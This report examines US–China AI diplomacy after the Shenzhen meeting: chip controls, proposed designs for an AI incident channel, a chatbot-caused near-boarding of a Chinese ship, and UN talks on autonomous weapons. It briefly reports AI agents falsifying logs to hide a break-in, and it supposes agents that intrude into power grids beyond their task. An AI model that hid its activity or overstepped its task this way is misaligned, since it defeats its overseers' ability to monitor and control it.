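On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not import. The Straits Times reports that the most advanced chip China could still buy, under licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that few Chinese orders were coming in.

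China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi went ahead with the meeting, met Trump at the airport and, according to the Chinese account, called for more cooperation on AI safety.

Bessent explains this by treating cooperation and rivalry as separate matters. In the interview of 20 November, he called for American laboratories to stay ahead and described Chinese models as dangerous, then said that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". Some evidence supports this view. Negotiators left chip controls out of the September talks on AI, and in November China did not make its cooperation on AI depend on the removal of the new rules. In 2022, by contrast, it stopped climate and military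 talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Another explanation is that the AI agreements survived because they barely constrain either government. Neither has to delay a model, admit an inspector or give up a weapon, and the incident channel does not yet require either to send a message. Before the September summit, analysts cited in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* expected the contest over AI, chips and rare earths to leave room only for symbolic agreements. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University likewise said Shenzhen would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

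The two explanations are hard to distinguish as long as cooperation requires no sacrifice, but they would imply different behavior if a safety measure affected the race. Suppose American testers found that one of their country's models could be made to attack power grids, and that explaining the flaw to China would also reveal how the model worked. Governments that kept safety separate from competition might find a way to share the warning, while governments that cooperated only when it required no sacrifice would keep quiet. So far, nothing the two countries have agreed to requires one. The one proposal that might, an exchange of testing methods, is expected but has not been agreed.

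There are also signs that the AI talks and the chip restrictions were never very separate. Bessent leads the talks, and his department helped draft the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in the same article that Beijing sees a good relationship with Trump as its best chance of stopping further restrictions. If she is right, China has a reason to keep talking about AI safety that has little to do with accidents, much as it seems to have valued the 2024 talks partly for the wider relationship. China would lose that reason if it concluded that Trump could not or would not stop further restrictions.

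The second explanation therefore fits the evidence better, although China's decision not to retaliate through the AI talks is some evidence against it. An agreement that survives because it is small may still be useful in an emergency. But this one has not faced a break in relations comparable to the one the American and Soviet navies faced after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A harder test may come soon, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group also expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls, which Trump may find hard to resist.

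## How would an AI incident channel work, and where could it fail?

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no procedure for using it. Researchers have proposed several procedures, and under any of them a warning would have to follow much the same route. Someone notices that an AI system has done something dangerous and reports it to their own government. An official decides whether it is serious enough to tell the other government. That government receives the warning and replies, and later the two sides work out what happened. A failure at any point can stop the warning or delay it until it is useless.

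### From detection to follow-up

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese power company while doing an unrelated task. The American company first has to notice the break-in. According to VOA, nearly 700 AI agents tried to hide their activity in the Hugging Face break-in by falsifying logs. Detection is even harder for downloadable models, which include most Chinese ones, because users can run and modify them without the developer's knowledge, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. A Chinese developer might therefore learn about an accident from the news.

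The company then has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other government office, but Asia Society notes that it is not a regulator and that its agreements with the laboratories are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but this is also voluntary and does not cover accidents after release. Companies also share information about flaws and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute.

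The European Union has a more definite procedure. Companies that sign its code of practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That schedule suits an inquiry into causes, but it would be far too slow for a power failure that Chinese officials might mistake for an American attack the same afternoon.

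Next, an official has to judge the event against a threshold, and the experts VOA interviewed suggested different ones. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the American agent entered the power company's network but switched nothing off, the intrusion would warrant a warning under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. Yet Chinese engineers who found an American program in a power station's control systems would be alarmed even if it had not caused an outage.

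A low threshold would also produce many needless warnings. Suppose American companies report 1,000 AI incidents a year, and China could mistake five of them for attacks. A loose test that flags 80% of those five and 2% of the harmless incidents would send China four useful warnings and about 20 needless ones. A strict test that flags 60% of the dangerous incidents and 0.2% of the harmless ones would send three useful warnings and about two needless ones. Chinese officials would probably take the shorter list more seriously, but they would get no warning of two dangerous incidents. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who observes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any broad category of AI-powered military crisis.

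An official who decides to warn the other government has to explain what happened, which networks it affected, what the sender is doing to stop it and whom to contact. The warning also has to reach someone who can understand it and act on it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about AI models often lack political authority and the people with authority often can't evaluate a model. An engineer at CAISI could explain the agent's fault but could not speak for the president. China also lacks a clearly empowered body for judging the risks of frontier models.

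The recipient should at least acknowledge the message and pass it to the operators of the affected network and to any commanders preparing a response. It could also send back technical details that would help the American company shut the agent down. No published rule requires the recipient to do any of this.

Follow-up would resemble the yearly reviews at which the American and Soviet navies compared their records of each encounter. The United States and China promised something similar in 2015, when Obama and Xi set up procedures for exchanging information and helping with investigations as part of an agreement that neither government would steal business secrets by cyber means for commercial gain. Recorded attacks by groups traced to China then fell sharply, as Yang and Zhang (2026) recall in *防止一场人工智能世界大战*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. But analysts think the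 fall began well before the agreement, and it may also have reflected a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. The 2015 agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether joint investigation works.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a mistake made with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to a summary by the Israeli news site Ynetnews, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding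 as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". The account depends on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

| Moment | What American officials believed | What a channel could have done |
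|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentifies the cargo | Nothing was wrong | Nothing |
| The report circulates and forces prepare to board | The ship was carrying nuclear parts | Little: a question to Beijing might have warned the supposed smugglers, and they might not have believed a denial |
| Officials find the error with aircraft in the air | The operation rested on a mistake | Explained the aircraft, if Chinese forces had noticed them |
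| American forces board the ship (this did not happen) | The cargo was not what they expected | Told Beijing quickly that the boarding was an error |
| The months afterwards | The military had narrowly avoided a crisis | Allowed both sides to compare safeguards |

An incident channel would have been most useful after a boarding. Even then, officials might have argued over whether the boarding counted as an AI incident, because American commanders would have ordered it deliberately and the chatbot would never have interacted with a Chinese system. Officials could also have explained the boarding over an ordinary diplomatic or military line.

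The United States also had little reason to report the near miss afterwards. If Chinese forces had not noticed the aircraft, a report would have embarrassed Washington without correcting any misunderstanding.

The best chance to stop the error came much earlier, inside the American military. Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for how analysts must verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. Requiring analysts to label findings made with AI, and a second person to check them against the original manifest, might have exposed the mistake before any aircraft took off.

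A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not have been enough, because humans made every important decision. War on the Rocks treats the case as one of several ways AI could distort human judgement. It also cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The case is strong evidence that AI could help cause an accidental war, but much weaker evidence for a hotline.

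### The main designs

The earliest of the main proposals, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), is largely a set of traffic rules for drones and other military systems that make some of their own decisions, especially at sea and in the air. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre call it an "international autonomous incidents agreement." Besides the 1972 naval agreement, they draw on prize law, which developed from the 12th century onward and regulated which ships a warship or privateer could attack, how ships identified themselves and how captors treated crews. Captains far from home had to decide such things alone, as an autonomous vessel might have to when it loses contact with its operators.

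Governments would also share information about autonomous systems they planned to send into disputed areas. Officers from the two militaries would discuss any questions, possibly over a hotline during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre see a great advantage in rules about behaviour because a foreign crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though it can't inspect the drone's software.

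Ideally, breaking a rule would be against a country's own interests. If every country announced that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, none would gain by firing first unless it wanted a conflict. But rules fail when they take away a weapon's main advantage. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to obey prize law, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

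War on the Rocks suggests a useful addition, a signal an uncrewed system could send to show that its operators have lost control of it. The crew of a nearby ship would then know without waiting for two governments to exchange messages. None of this would help much with the agent in the power company's network, where there may be nobody watching and the program's behaviour is much harder to see.

In a Lawfare article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argues for a line covering both military and civilian systems, based on the American–Soviet hotline of 1963 and the nuclear accidents agreement of 1971. The two countries could set up a new line or explicitly agree to discuss AI on the existing ones. In one of Ruhl's two examples, an American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know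 that whatever the system does next is unintended. In the other, China calls Washington for help after learning that a civilian model from a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure.

Ruhl also proposes that each government announce major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the 1971 agreement required notice of certain missile launches. This would require much more disclosure than accident reports do. A rival's radar can detect a missile launch anyway, but a training run may be a commercial secret. When Ruhl wrote, an executive order required American companies to tell the US government about large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the government would now need another way to collect the information before it could share any.

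A third design puts regular meetings first. Godek and Elmgren wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it

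A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Godek and Elmgren take this format from the US–Chinese maritime talks, but would leave physical encounters between military AI systems to existing defence channels. The model has a weakness, since China suspended those maritime talks for almost two years. It would still address several of the gaps described above. For example, officials could debate the meaning of "serious incident" before an emergency instead of starting during one.

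Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe an emergency line that could accompany such a dialogue. It would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, and officials would keep it working by exchanging regular non-emergency messages. They would place it in civilian agencies because they think a political dispute is more likely to interrupt military contacts. The line could, for example, connect the US State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The State Department already runs the US side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so it has experience handling such messages.

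MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most modest design, an exchange among technical experts. The experts would compare how they test models and reduce risks. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures such as invented facts and defective code. It would exclude chip controls and Chinese access to American models. The experts might also promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent developments, but MacCarthy and Schonander mention this only as a possibility.

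The expert exchange they propose would help little in an emergency, but it suits the case of the Chinese ship better than any hotline does. The chatbot's false answer was the kind of reliability failure they want experts to discuss. If Chinese analysts had made a similar mistake and found a good way to catch it, American officials could have used the method without either government admitting to a particular incident.

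The plan announced in September, with a dialogue and a separate incident channel, looks most like the two IAPS proposals combined. Nothing published yet shows whether it includes what would make them work, above all shared definitions and routine practice.

### Accident or attack?

All these designs except the traffic rules depend on recognising an AI incident, and there is no shared definition of one. Elmgren and Koh propose defining it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This sensibly leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate, but it might also leave out the agent that sat in the power company's network and did no damage. The EU has a law on the subject, but *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the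 act's definition of a "serious" incident as vague.

Defining a reportable incident is harder for AI than it was for ships. According to War on the Rocks, AI is hard to limit through arms control because it has both civilian and military uses, it is changing fast, its future military value is uncertain, and governments are reluctant to disclose what they have. A voluntary accident channel doesn't depend on catching cheats, but rapid change and secrecy still affect it. A list of reportable events based on today's agents could be out of date within a year. The American and Soviet navies didn't settle every kind of dangerous manoeuvre in 1972, and governments could likewise start with a few examples that plainly count, such as an agent entering the other country's power grid, and revise the list at each meeting.

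Even with a good definition, officials may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. In proposals described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an outsider's control. Its owner may not know which has happened. Horowitz and Scharre add that a system can also follow its programming perfectly and still do something its commander would not have wanted.

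A government in this position could send a short message before it had an explanation, confirming that the system was its own, that it had not ordered the action and that it was trying to stop it. Its political leaders could do this only if they knew what their own cyber forces were doing. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A hotline can't solve that problem, but Sisson's proposal that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems might help, because it would slow the exchange down.

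A deliberate attacker could also use the channel to lie. Yang and Zhang warn that uncertainty about intentions could either provoke retaliation or give cover to deliberate attackers. In a hypothetical case, China discovers 100 AI intrusions from the United States, half of them accidents, and Washington reports all 50 accidents. If Washington also passes off 20 of the 50 deliberate intrusions as accidents, about 71% of its reports are true. If it passes off 40, the figure falls to 56%, and a report adds almost nothing to what China already knew.

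The U.S. and Chinese militaries start with little trust in each other's statements about AI safety. Retired Chinese military leaders described the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid multilateral restrictions, according to CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), while American observers doubted that China was serious about those restrictions.

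A warning that arrives before the victim notices an intrusion is more credible than an excuse made afterwards, because a spy would not want to reveal an intrusion that nobody has found. The sender can also provide details that the recipient can check in its own network, and help to remove the program. These steps make lying harder, though a skilled attacker might still sacrifice one discovered program to protect another.

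Elmgren and Koh would keep blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts elsewhere, which could keep the conversation technical. But in the most dangerous cases, nobody knows yet whether the act was hostile. A rule that sends those cases elsewhere could leave the channel unused when states most need it.

### What governments risk by using a channel

An honest incident report can reveal secrets. If a military AI agent escapes into a foreign network, reporting it may reveal that the agent could break in, which flaw it used and where else it might be. Even the US benchmark for the most capable cyber models is classified under the June executive order because, according to Asia Society, publishing it could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. The two countries could avoid some of this problem by defining incidents by their effects, such as entry into a hospital's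 network, rather than by a model's abilities. A sender could also describe what the system did without explaining how it works.

Exchanging testing methods carries a different risk because, as Horowitz and Scharre observe, better testing could make a rival's military AI more effective as well as safer. A government has to decide whether it fears an enemy weapon that works more than one that fails unpredictably. An unreliable system looks more dangerous to both sides if it helps detect nuclear attacks, but the answer is less clear for an ordinary combat drone.

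Even a truthful and timely warning may go unanswered, as several American calls to Beijing have. Not all calls have failed, however. Ruhl recounts that the US military reportedly used the defence telephone link in 2020 to reassure Chinese officers who feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack.

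A written warning would be safer than a call because the recipient can read it without agreeing to a conversation. Moving the channel to civilian agencies may help less than Elmgren and Koh hope, since China broke off its climate talks with Washington in 2022 even though they were civilian. The American side can also let a channel lapse. The one begun in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the US administration changed.

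Finally, a channel might encourage recklessness. A government that expects its rival to accept an apology may test its systems less carefully or send unreliable ones closer to the other side's forces. Horowitz and Scharre describe the conditions for this, although they don't raise it as an objection to their own proposal. They note that militaries already accept some accidents as normal and that competition can tempt them to cut testing short.

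How much this matters depends on how well the channel works. In the earlier example of an escaped agent, an explanation that the other side believed reduced the chance of escalation from 2% to 0.5%. With ten such accidents a year, the expected number of escalations would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and accidents would have to more than quadruple before the channel made escalation more likely. If the other side only half believed the explanations and the chance fell only to 1.5%, an increase from ten accidents to 14 would be enough. A channel that neither side trusts could be worse than none if governments relied on it to excuse their accidents.

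The calculation leaves out the direct harm from each accident. If a foreign AI agent cuts power to a hospital, messages between the two governments don't undo the harm. The governments could limit the temptation by reviewing, after each incident, what the responsible government had changed. If it kept reporting the same fault, its excuses would become less believable. Follow-up would therefore do more than help governments learn from mistakes, which is a reason to prefer a standing dialogue to a hotline alone.

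## What have UN talks on military AI produced?

UN members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, nine years before Biden and Xi promised talks on AI. They have since agreed on a set of principles and on a text that could form the basis of an agreement, and in November 2026 they agreed to two more years of work. They have not agreed on any binding rule. The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI by large majorities, but the United States and Russia voted against all three main resolutions in December 2025.

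The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties make rules for particular weapons in separate agreements called protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the states that joined it, but the Convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block its adoption.

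Each of the UN's 193 members has a vote in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms them in December. No country can block a resolution by itself, as it can in the Convention, but resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so a government that dislikes one can ignore it.

### The talks from 2014 to 2025

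The Convention's parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a drone strike even if nobody could have predicted which vehicle the drone would hit.

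The parties hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. In December 2021, they failed to agree on any restriction because Russia, the United States and others resisted, according to *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* in the German magazine Stern. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The American delegation, then under Biden, preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what the law already required. Switzerland's delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes. Campaigners called the Convention a dead end and suggested that willing countries agree among themselves first and then press the others, an approach that had largely worked for anti-personnel mines.

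The parties stayed with the Convention and gave the experts new instructions. The 2021 conference asked them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They deliberately left open what kind of instrument, which could be anything from a political declaration to a treaty. They gave the experts three years and asked them to finish by the end of 2025 if possible (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), but the experts needed most of 2026 as well.

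The parties' yearly meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. But they did set dates for the experts' last sessions and for the next Review Conference.

### The text on the table in 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript). The report contained the elements of a possible instrument, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all parties to the Convention, and although they may have disliked parts of the report, none of them used their power to block it.

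The definition matters because governments can't restrict a weapon until they agree on what it is. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons in general terms as weapons that, once someone activates them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target from a distance is not an autonomous weapon. A weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

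Many supporters of binding rules want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, would ban those whose effects nobody can predict and those that directly target people. Its proposal would make a drone that attacks any person it detects illegal, but a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might remain legal, perhaps with limits on where and for how long a crew could leave it in automatic mode. These rules would limit arms, but the ban on unpredictable weapons would also prevent some accidents.

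The experts did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners. Of these, 66 were parties to the Convention, just over half its members.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiating a legally binding instrument. A two-thirds majority of the Convention's parties would be 86 states, so the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules would probably have won a vote. But decisions required consensus, so they also needed the agreement of the United States,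 Russia and Israel, which opposed binding rules.

Russia also invoked the rule over questions of procedure. Diplomats told The News International that Russia's objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week (*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Delegates then negotiated through the last night until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. A government can use up much of a five-day conference with procedural objections, without having to argue against human control of weapons. Procedural disagreements also prevented the conference from reviewing, as planned, how countries were carrying out the Convention's existing rules.

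The parties agreed that the experts would spend two more years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The parties agreed on the verb "elaborate" rather than "negotiate" and did not promise that the result would be binding. A single government will still be able to reject a protocol in 2028.

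Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, was pleased that the Convention had agreed to work on an instrument after more than ten years of discussion.

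Campaigners were much less satisfied. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

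Both verdicts have some basis. The talks have made formal progress, with the experts' task moving from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and the instrument itself in 2026. But the United States and Russia have resisted binding limits since at least 2021, and nothing agreed in November requires them to accept such limits. Meanwhile, activists say armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets by themselves, though not yet widely.

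### How countries voted in the General Assembly

The Assembly has voted on three kinds of resolution about military AI. One deals with autonomous weapons and encourages the Geneva talks. Another, which the Netherlands and South Korea introduced in 2024, covers military uses of AI more generally. The third, which Mexico introduced in 2025, covers AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. The table compares the Assembly's votes of December 2025, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, with earlier votes in the First Committee.

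| Resolution | Vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | Committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | Against | Probably for |
| Military AI in general | Assembly, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | Probably for |
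| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against | Not against |

The UN's summaries list the states that opposed the general resolution or abstained, and China is not among them. For the nuclear resolution, the summaries list only the nine opponents. China is not one of them, but it may have abstained.

Small changes in the totals mean little because attendance varies. In 2023 the resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in committee but only 152 in the full Assembly a few weeks later. The 2024 resolution received 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024). In 2025, 156 states supported the committee's text, according to Stop Killer Robots. The committee approved another resolution in October 2026, and the Red Cross counted 163 states in favour of its call to negotiate an instrument. Support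 has stayed high even though the 2025 resolution referred only to "future negotiations".

The change in the American position matters more. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the general resolution in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

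Explaining the US vote in November 2025, the American delegate said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to the United Nations' transcript of the *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said that deciding AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty" and would stifle innovation, and that the resolution risked being a first step toward that. The delegate also rejected the resolution's references to human rights law, but welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN.

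The resolution was mild. Its main new element was a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all members, to exchange views on military AI. The UN estimated the extra cost at $77,600. The Dutch delegate said that the sponsors had no fixed end point in mind and wanted to move step by step. The United States therefore objected more to where the process might lead than to what the text required.

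Yet on the same day, the United States joined a consensus to set up a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, despite objecting to the cost and to references to gender and the UN's development goals. The Trump administration evidently doesn't reject every UN process on technology and security, though it treats AI as a special case.

Russia objected for different reasons. It saw the general resolution as an attempt to promote a Western idea of "responsible" AI, including through military AI summits outside the UN. It also thought the text exaggerated the risks, since AI could reduce errors in the use of weapons. Some supporters also had complaints. Mexico voted for the resolution but said that countries had never agreed on what "responsible use" meant, and that the sponsors had resisted clear references to human control.

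### Why Washington opposed a promise similar to its own

In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that demanded human control of the systems used to command those weapons. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the American–Chinese affirmation and urges other countries to make similar ones.

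Trump replaced Biden between the two events. That probably explains why the United States changed its vote on the general resolution, which came before the Assembly in both years. It explains the nuclear vote less well, because Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution without any comparable change of policy towards the UN. Biden's government might have opposed it too.

The two texts also differ in what they cover.

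| | American–Chinese affirmation (2024) | Assembly resolution (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What humans should control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The whole system of command, control and communications |
| Wording | Each government affirms its own position | The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight |
| Further steps | None | Publish national policies, discuss safeguards in international forums |
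| Nuclear disarmament | Not mentioned | Human control is needed until states eliminate all nuclear weapons |

If software reroutes a message to a missile base because an enemy has jammed a satellite, the 2024 American–Chinese affirmation doesn't apply, since no machine has decided to use a weapon. The resolution, however, might require a person to oversee the software. It also warns that AI could produce false information or leave leaders less time to think, dangers the affirmation doesn't mention.

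But the wider scope can't be the whole reason for the opposition. The resolution notes that France and Britain have already promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. That promise is broader than the American–Chinese one and quite close to what the Assembly demanded, so the two countries seem to have objected to something other than human control.

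Russia gave its reasons most openly. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that such sensitive matters should be discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and called the resolution premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that the American delegate gave no separate reason for this vote when speaking on the nuclear resolutions, but referred listeners to a joint statement with Britain and France.

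Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. These six governments agree on little else, which suggests they did not want countries without nuclear weapons to set rules for their arsenals. Mexico had tried to make the resolution acceptable to them, and the text created no new body and had no budget. Egypt's delegate, who voted for it, regretted that it had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that nuclear-armed states had still rejected it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) also lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's main limits.

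The same divide appeared in December 2026 at a meeting of the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. They called for full human control of nuclear arsenals, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

A promise between two rivals also gives each government something in return. In 2024 the United States got the same commitment from China that it made itself. Voting for the resolution would have brought it no new promise from Russia, which voted against. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, the Trump administration later accepted, in a conversation with Xi, human involvement in major military actions. That would mean the administration is at least open to human control when it can agree on it directly with a rival, without giving the UN a role.

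### How the UN route does on the four tests

The Geneva talks have a mixed record of reaching agreement. The parties agreed on the 2019 principles, the experts' text and the work to 2028, but none of these sets a binding limit. The General Assembly has adopted all of its main resolutions on military AI, though it needed only a majority.

The consensus rule gives the Geneva talks one advantage in securing participation, because anything the parties adopt has at least the passive acceptance of the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The General Assembly's resolutions have far more supporters than they need, but they lack the support of the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals.

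Neither route has produced anything that a government could use in an emergency. There is no UN hotline for military AI and no duty to report an accident. If an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake, the 2019 principles would help lawyers decide who was responsible, but they don't specify whom either government should call. Even afterwards, outsiders might not learn enough to apply the principles because, according to Anews' explainer, public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

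The Geneva talks have survived political disruption better than the American–Chinese dialogue on AI, which stopped for two years after one meeting. They have continued through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several American changes of government and the suspension of military contacts between Washington and Beijing. But the participants have often agreed only to meet again. The 31-minute meeting and the cancelled sessions of 2026 show that a process can formally continue while doing little work.

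The talks have still produced useful legal analysis. An army that uses an autonomous weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross and others have used the talks to explain why these duties are difficult to meet when a commander can't predict what a weapon will hit. A country can apply that reasoning to its own weapons without waiting for a treaty. The experts' definition could also save time in other negotiations, including those between the United States and China.

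The Assembly's votes also create a public record of what each government accepts. For example, the United States supported the general resolution in 2024 and opposed it in 2025, and its explanation is public. The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen left no comparable record, so it would be much harder to show that either leader had changed position.

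## What has the UN produced on AI in general, and which powers have resisted it?

The UN has moved faster on civilian AI than on autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to report on the evidence, and a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both began work within a year. Neither can make rules or inspect laboratories, yet the United States has opposed both, and the countries that support them disagree about their purpose.

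### What the General Assembly created

An advisory body of 39 people proposed the panel and the meetings in September 2024. Later that month, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to create both. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details.

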